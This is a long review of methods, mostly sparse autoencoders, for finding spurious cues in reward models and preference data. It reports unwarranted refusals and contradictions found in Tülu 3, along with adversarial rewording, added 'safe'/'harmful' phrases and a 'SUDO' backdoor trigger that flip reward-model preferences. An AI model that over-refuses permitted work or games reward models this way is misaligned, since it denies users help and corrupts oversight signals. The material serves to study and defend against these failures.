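LMArena's voters favoured Markdown, and many reward models do too. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this preference without retraining the models. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and a plain-text copy of each with the same wording. The study started from a known cue and looked for the features that represent it.

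For each feature, the researchers measured how much its activity rose with Markdown and how much that rise varied between pairs. They kept the ten features whose rise was largest relative to its variation. When a reward model scores a response, the method sets these ten features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest. The SAEs came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers used only the first ten layers, where the SAEs still reconstructed the reward models' activations well.

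The researchers tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. The incorrect answer has the better formatting in Hard pairs, the correct answer does in Easy pairs, and both have the same formatting in Normal pairs. The table gives average accuracy over the six models. The last row is their simpler baseline, which subtracts the average difference between activations for Markdown and plain text without using an SAE.

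| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

Accuracy changed in the expected directions, and the Normal pairs show little harm to the models' judgement of content. But much of the bias remained, as the gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank only from about 42 points to about 30.

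Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that a sparse decomposition is a prerequisite for removing the bias. The baseline was too crude to establish that, because it subtracted the full difference from every token, formatted or not. In two of the models, this reversed the preference, with accuracy of about 20 percent on Easy pairs and 81 percent on Hard ones. A weaker subtraction might have worked better, but they report only one strength. They also report no test of an even simpler method, stripping the Markdown from both answers before scoring them. They used text embeddings only to remove near-duplicate prompts.

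Searching the features' existing labels for "bold text" could easily have missed two of the selected features. One fires on the double asterisks that mark bold text, but its label describes sections that highlight key attributes of items. The other fires on emphasis markers, but its label is about data structures in programming. The matched pairs made it possible to find the features without relying on their labels.

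Suppressing the ten features affected other models differently. The researchers had selected the features on the Skywork reward model. When they suppressed the same features in Tülu 3's reward model, accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent on Hard pairs but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent on Easy pairs, and overall accuracy dropped by 6.5 points. Tülu 3's model may use these features to judge whether an answer is clear.

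The same procedure worked on politeness in a smaller test. The researchers added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and coding pairs. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5 to 61.0 percent, a difference of nine pairs, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0 percent. The drop confirms that polite phrases can sway this reward model, though only slightly.

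*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice among known cues. It starts with a list of attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and trains an SAE-style encoder with one entry tied to each. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward model's scores vary with them and by how much correcting for them would change the scores. It then edits only the reward model's last layer, and requires no preference labels.

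Across five reward models, the method raised accuracy by an average of 18.0 points on Arena votes where style conflicts with the preferred answer. The better of two retraining baselines, neither of which used embeddings to look for cues, gained 4.8 points. Like reward shaping on Dolci, the method works only on properties that someone has already named, so it leaves any other cues in the model.

### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

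A reward model can also prefer one answer, then prefer the other after a change that should not matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests three such changes on pairs that a model had first ranked correctly:

- GPT-4o rewords both answers, concentrating on the words that most affect the score, for up to 15 rounds.
- The better answer gets an added warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets a statement that it is helpful and safe. The researchers try up to five such pairs of phrases.
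- The prompt gets the word "SUDO". This applies only to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reverse its preferences at that word.

The table shows how often the first two changes reversed a correct preference on harmlessness data from HH-RLHF.

| Reward model | Rewording | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 33.1% |
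| Beaver 7B | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned model, 7B | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The trigger word reversed 92.5 percent of the poisoned model's correct preferences. The effect of the added phrases suggests a spurious cue, since calling an answer safe does not make it safer. But a warning that an answer may be misleading is a reason to trust it less, so part of this effect could be reasonable. Adding only the endorsement to the worse answer would be a cleaner test. Rewording avoids this problem, but its results do not identify any particular property that the model rewards.

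The researchers trained SAEs on the reward models' activations and used a classifier to distinguish altered pairs from unaltered ones. For rewordings on the first Skywork model, the classifier was 94.6 percent accurate with SAE features and 50.9 percent accurate with raw activations, which is about chance. On the poisoned model, a linear classifier and a classifier on principal components also performed near chance on rewordings, while the classifier using SAE features reached 92.7 percent. These baselines are the most thorough in any of the reward-model studies, though none of them used text embeddings.

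Part of the SAE's advantage over the raw baseline may come from when each method averaged over tokens. The baseline averaged activations over all tokens before classifying them, which can hide a brief change in a long answer. The SAE processed each token separately before the results were averaged. Comparing the SAE with a baseline that also examined single tokens would show how much of the advantage comes from the SAE's features.

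The classifier had also partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. When Claude did the rewording instead, accuracy with SAE features fell from 94.6 to 72.5 percent, which was still better than the 53.5 percent for raw activations.

To test whether the features caused the reversals, the researchers suppressed the 200 features that had increased most after each change. They compared this with suppressing 200 random features in the poisoned model. The table shows how many reversed preferences each method corrected.

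| Change to the text | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Rewording | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The selected features clearly mattered for the trigger word and, to a lesser extent, for the added phrases. For rewording, random features did just as well, so this test gives no evidence that the selected features caused those reversals.

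A correction that learned a separate weight for each SAE feature did better on added phrases, fixing 92.0 percent of the reversals they caused. The same method fixed 74.9 percent when applied to raw activations and 78.5 percent when applied to principal components. With SAE features, it fixed only 26.6 percent of the reversals caused by rewording.

All of these methods need examples of altered text to learn from, and the paper leaves detection without them to future work. The features do help locate a known kind of manipulation, since the words that most activate them include the added phrases and the trigger.

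## What simpler methods find, and where features mislead

Few of the studies so far compared features with embedding clusters for finding cues. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for HypotheSAEs, the method that the analysis of preference votes later built on.

### Clusters and features on the same texts

HypotheSAEs starts with texts that each have an outcome, such as headlines and their click rates. The researchers train an SAE on text embeddings, then fit a lasso regression that predicts the outcome from the SAE's features. The regression includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and the researchers adjust it until 20 features remain. GPT-4o labels these features, and each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

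They gave three other methods the same task:

- BERTopic clusters text embeddings, and a language model describes each cluster. A lasso regression again picks 20.
- NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from embeddings. A language model describes what each unit of the network responds to, and a description stays only if it improves the predictions.
- HypoGeniC shows a language model examples with their outcomes, asks for hypotheses, and asks for new ones based on the examples it got wrong.

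GPT-4o-mini then marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 hypotheses significantly predicted the outcome in a joint regression, after a correction for running 20 tests.

| Texts and outcome | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, clicks | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Restaurant reviews, star rating | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
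| Speeches in Congress, party | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Total out of 60 | 45 | 23 | 24 | 20 |

The headline data most resembles preference data because each item is a pair of headlines for the same article. Embedding clusters mostly capture topic, as with the school mathematics solutions, and topic does little to predict which headline in a pair did better. The only significant cluster concerned emotional reactions to short videos. The features showed that surprise was associated with more clicks and questions to the reader with fewer. Clustering came much closer to matching the features on reviews and speeches, where a text's topic does help predict the outcome.

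Clustering also did well when the right answers were topics. In a test on congressional bills, the outcome was 1 if a bill belonged to any of five known topics. BERTopic's descriptions matched those topics better than the SAE's did (0.88 versus 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1), although the SAE scored higher on two other measures.

BERTopic was also the cheapest method, at $0.19 on the speeches. HypotheSAEs cost $1.29, HypoGeniC $11.02 and NLParam $69.92. The last two have a language model check hypotheses against every training example. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models might propose better hypotheses.

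Movva and colleagues also compared features with counts of 300 short phrases that economists had earlier listed as typical of Republican or Democratic speakers. The counts alone predicted party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant alongside the counts. The phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats but doesn't show their opinion of these companies, while the matching feature label describes criticism of them.

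### Cues that ordinary regression also found

Features did worse as inputs to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared logistic regression on SAE features with five standard methods on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score. The SAE probe won on 14 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. It also brought no consistent gain when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were corrupted.

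Much of the apparent gain from max-pooling, which Jiang and colleagues use to turn features into tags, came from comparing it with methods that used only the last token. On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes with max-pooling beat the standard methods 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent for SAE probes on the last token alone. Adding a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to reduced that share to 8.7 percent.

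The features did expose faults in two datasets. One was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text also fired on many sentences labelled grammatical, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13 percent disagreement, so the models may have been stricter than people.

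A logistic regression on the activations flagged mostly the same sentences. The single feature did better on the mislabelled ones, probably because the regression had learned to reproduce the faulty labels. But both were about equally accurate overall on the corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

The other dataset contained a clear spurious cue. Its task was to tell ChatGPT text from human text, and one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the last token was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and more often a space in the human texts. A classifier could therefore do well without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

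Logistic regression led to the same cue in this case too. When the researchers ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of web text and other documents, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Counting the final characters in each class would have been even simpler, but someone would have had to think of checking them.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), the five researchers behind HypotheSAEs, responded to results like these in *Position*. They argue that SAEs are weak at acting on known concepts but strong at discovering unknown ones. Whether a text mentions a basketball player, for example, is a known concept, so someone can collect examples and train a classifier on the full activations. Using an SAE for this only discards information. Even on preference votes, SAE features kept 84 percent of the embeddings' predictive gain.

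Finding out which concepts predict a vote is a different task because it requires a list of candidate concepts, which a classifier on raw activations doesn't provide. Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does less harm here, because once the analyst has used it to identify a concept, a language model can label the texts for that concept without the feature.

The argument accounts for much of the evidence, but the ChatGPT texts are a partial exception. A plain classifier identified full stops as a cue even though nobody had named them in advance. This counterexample is weaker because the researchers tried the classifier after they had learned from the feature what to expect. A single classifier also combines every cue it uses into one score. Where several cues are present, as in most preference data, Kantamneni and colleagues accept that separate features have a theoretical advantage.

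Checking a concept directly removes false leads, but it cannot reveal a cue if no feature for it came up.

### Predicting changes in a model's values

Embeddings and activations can also help predict the effects of training without an SAE. In 2026, researchers measured which values Olmo 3 7B expressed after each stage of training. They used 43,960 questions, each of which set two values from a list of 265 against each other. A language model judged how far each answer favoured either value, and a Bradley-Terry model converted these judgements into a score for each value. Instruction fine-tuning made the model's values safer and DPO then made them less safe, which is consistent with the rise in harmful responses that Bhalla and colleagues found after DPO on the same data.

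The researchers then tried to predict such changes from the training data. For DPO, they represented each pair by the difference between its chosen and rejected responses. For SFT, they used the difference between the response in the data and the one the model would have written. They averaged these differences over the dataset and measured how well the average lined up with a direction for each value. They did this with text embeddings, the model's activations, and gradients of the training loss.

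Activations predicted the changes better than embeddings for DPO, but worse for SFT. One exception was an SFT dataset of harmless-looking programming questions with buggy answers. Training on it lowered some safety-related values. Activations predicted the changes moderately well, but embeddings gave no useful prediction, presumably because the texts were about ordinary programming.

Part of this success may come from detecting shifts in how often a model refuses. Many values rise and fall with a model's general tendency to refuse, so a method that detects only those shifts would get much of the ranking right.

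The predictions failed on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. Olmo became less safe after training on them, even though the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones. This is probably because even the chosen responses were much less safe than Olmo's own. Any method that compares only the two responses in a pair can fail in the same way, including the SAE searches of LMArena and Dolci. Comparing the chosen responses with the model's own would help reveal the problem.

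### Tracing a behaviour without features

Xiao and Aranguri also worked without an SAE. To trace Olmo 2's compliance with harmful requests that end in a harmless instruction, they ranked its preference pairs by activation differences, using 150 prompts that triggered this behavior. They compared this ranking with one based on gradients and one from GPT-5-mini, which scored how much more toxic each pair's chosen response was than the rejected one.

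The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. Without any change to the data, it was 7.6 percent.

| Pairs ranked by | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.8 | 6.7 | 5.0 | None |
| Activation differences | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | $30 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 5.8 | 2.5 | $320 |
| Language model | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | $500 |

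The language model was best at choosing a small set of pairs to remove. Removing the 3,000 pairs it ranked highest cut harmful responses by more than half, but removing 30,000 did not reduce them further. Activation differences worked better for large changes to the data, and were far cheaper once Xiao and Aranguri had assembled the 150 prompts.

The 78 percent reduction from swapping labels is best judged against the row for chance, where swapping 30,000 random pairs reduced harmful responses by about 35 percent, perhaps because it weakened the effect of preference training as a whole. Swapping also lowered the score on school mathematics from 72.5 to about 68 percent, while removing pairs did not.

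A cruder method, filtering by which model wrote the response, worked even better. Twenty language models had written the responses, and some were over-represented among the chosen responses in the most suspicious pairs. Dropping all the data from the worst four cut harmful responses to between 1.2 and 3.3 percent, depending on the ranking used to pick those models. Xiao and Aranguri, writing for Goodfire, report that this did not lower the mathematics score. A developer who records which model wrote each response can try this without an SAE, but would still need to rank the pairs first to choose which models to drop.

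All these rankings start from a known behaviour. The comparison also left out SAE features, so it is unclear how a ranking by a "complies with harmful request" feature would have compared.

### Attributes written by a language model

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, replace the SAE's dictionary with one in plain language. A language model reads the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data and describes their attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". Their tool SURF then searches for combinations of attributes that make a model misbehave:

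1. The user describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes drawn at random.
3. The model under test answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it.
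5. It draws new attributes according to these weights and repeats the process, typically up to 20 times.

An attribute in three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240. One that appears in only one kept prompt, with a score of 90, has a weight of 90, so the search will draw it much less often.

The search found odd failures in leading models of late 2025. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. For Tülu 3, 85 percent of the 75 prompts the search returned led to an unwarranted contradiction and 97 percent to an unwarranted refusal. These rates come from a search for failures, so they do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. When the researchers rephrased prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, failure rates mostly stayed in the tens of percent, so the failures did not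 depend on one particular wording.

A companion tool, TURF, traces such a failure back to the training data. It labels features of the data in words, clusters them, and looks for a property of the prompt that could have triggered the behaviour. Murray and colleagues also report retraining on altered data to test whether the patterns they found caused the behaviour.

They call their approach complementary to that of Jiang and colleagues, who started from a pattern in the same data and then asked whether Tülu 3 had learned it. Starting from behaviour guarantees that the model does what the analyst is investigating. But the user has to describe the kind of failure, and probably nobody would have written a description that covered "I hope it is correct". TURF also searches only the SFT data, so it would miss any habit that the Tülu 3 model under test picked up later, during preference training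 or reinforcement learning.

### Labels that name the wrong thing

SAE features let an analyst find a cue without naming it in advance, but the features' labels can be wrong. In the CivilComments data, Nick and Lily found that features for offensive language occurred together with one labelled "black holes", which actually fired on the word "black". An analyst who trusted the label would have reported a link between offensive language and astronomy and missed one that probably concerned race. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, although its label described names of researchers and scientific authors.

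Labels can also be too general to distinguish features. For example, 537 features share the label "Offensive request from the user", though each may respond to something different.

The usual safeguard is a new label and a language-model judge, as in the comparisons of models' answers. Movva and colleagues worked out how much a label's accuracy matters. Let S be the gap in average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

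|S_label − S_feature| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the label fits the feature. It is the lower of two rates: how often the label applies when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the label applies. The quantity q is the smaller of the share of texts without the property and the share in which the feature is inactive.

Suppose responses with a certain feature win 30 percentage points more often than those without it, and q is 0.8. If m is 0.9, the gap for the labelled property can differ from the feature's gap by at most 12.5 points, so responses with that property must win at least 17.5 points more often than those without it. If m is 0.6, the gaps can differ by up to 50 points, so the labelled property might have no connection with winning.

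Some errors remain even with new labels and a judge. The judge checks whether texts have the property named in the label, so it can confirm that the word "black" is common in insulting comments without showing whether the comments are about race. When the same language model writes the label and applies it, as in most of Jiang and colleagues' work, it may misread the same texts at both steps.

### Two billion pairs

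Jiang and colleagues' SAE has 2.1 billion pairs of features. Even if none were truly linked, a test at the usual 5 percent level would flag about 107 million of them. A simple correction that keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent would require a p-value below about 0.00000000002 for each pair, and few real links would meet that threshold in a sample of 5,000 texts.

Nick and Lily dealt with this by dropping very rare and very common features, setting high cutoffs, and reading the remaining examples. Jiang and colleagues had a language model recheck the pairs on a subset of the same texts. Rechecking can show whether the two properties really occur together in those texts, but not whether they would in a new sample, because the search picked the pairs for being extreme in this one.

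Held-out data solves that problem with little downside. HypotheSAEs searches for hypotheses in one part of the data and tests only 20 of them on the rest, so each needs a p-value below 0.0025. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise argues that researchers who generate many hypotheses from features should use tests designed for large numbers of them.

A link that holds in held-out data can still be an artefact. If a data source adds the same stock sentence to all its answers, that sentence will appear in both halves of the split. Testing on held-out data from the same collection can rule out coincidence but not a quirk of the collection, and it does not show that a model will learn the link.

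### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, in which an SAE represents one concept with many narrow features, can hide a large effect. Suppose 30 percent of rejected responses and 10 percent of chosen ones are refusals, a difference of 20 points. If ten features each cover a tenth of the refusals, the frequency of each feature differs by only 2 points. The search that Jiang and colleagues used to compare models drops features with a difference below 3 points, so it would drop all ten before merging similar ones.

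Bhalla and colleagues' feature clusters reduce this problem, but only for features that tend to fire on the same texts, and the parts of a split concept do not always do so. For example, a feature for refusing sexual requests and one for refusing to help with weapons may rarely fire together, so they could end up in different groups even though a developer would want to count both as refusals.

Feature absorption causes a general feature to stay off in some cases it should cover. For example, an SAE might have one feature for apologies and another for the phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't". Every use of the phrase is an apology, so activating both features is redundant. Because training rewards the SAE for activating few features, it can learn to encode the apology in the narrower feature and leave the general one off. Someone who uses the general feature to label apologies would then miss these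 highly formulaic ones.

Jiang and colleagues list absorption among the weaknesses of their method. Having a language model mark every text for apologies would correct the count, but only if someone thinks to ask about apologies. If absorption has pushed the general apology tag far down the list, nobody may see it and think to check. Some newer SAE designs are meant to reduce absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs from 2023 and 2024, including one of these newer ones, and found only a slight improvement in probes, which was not statistically significant.

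### What the SAE was trained on

An SAE can only learn features for patterns that are common enough in its training texts, and a feature may be narrower than its label suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified mentions of living rooms in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. In a multilingual preference dataset, such a feature would count a cue in one language and miss it in the others.

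Feature labels similarly depend on the example texts used to write them. Jiang and colleagues relabeled the Goodfire SAE's features using chat conversations and texts from the Pile, and searches then worked better on collections that resembled those texts. Relabeling can correct a misleading label, but it cannot add a feature that the SAE never learned.

Training a new SAE on the data under study is the more thorough remedy, and it can be quick. The SAEs in HypotheSAEs have only about a thousand features, and the whole procedure took 18 minutes on 114,000 speeches. But these small SAEs take text embeddings as input, so they miss any information the embeddings have lost.
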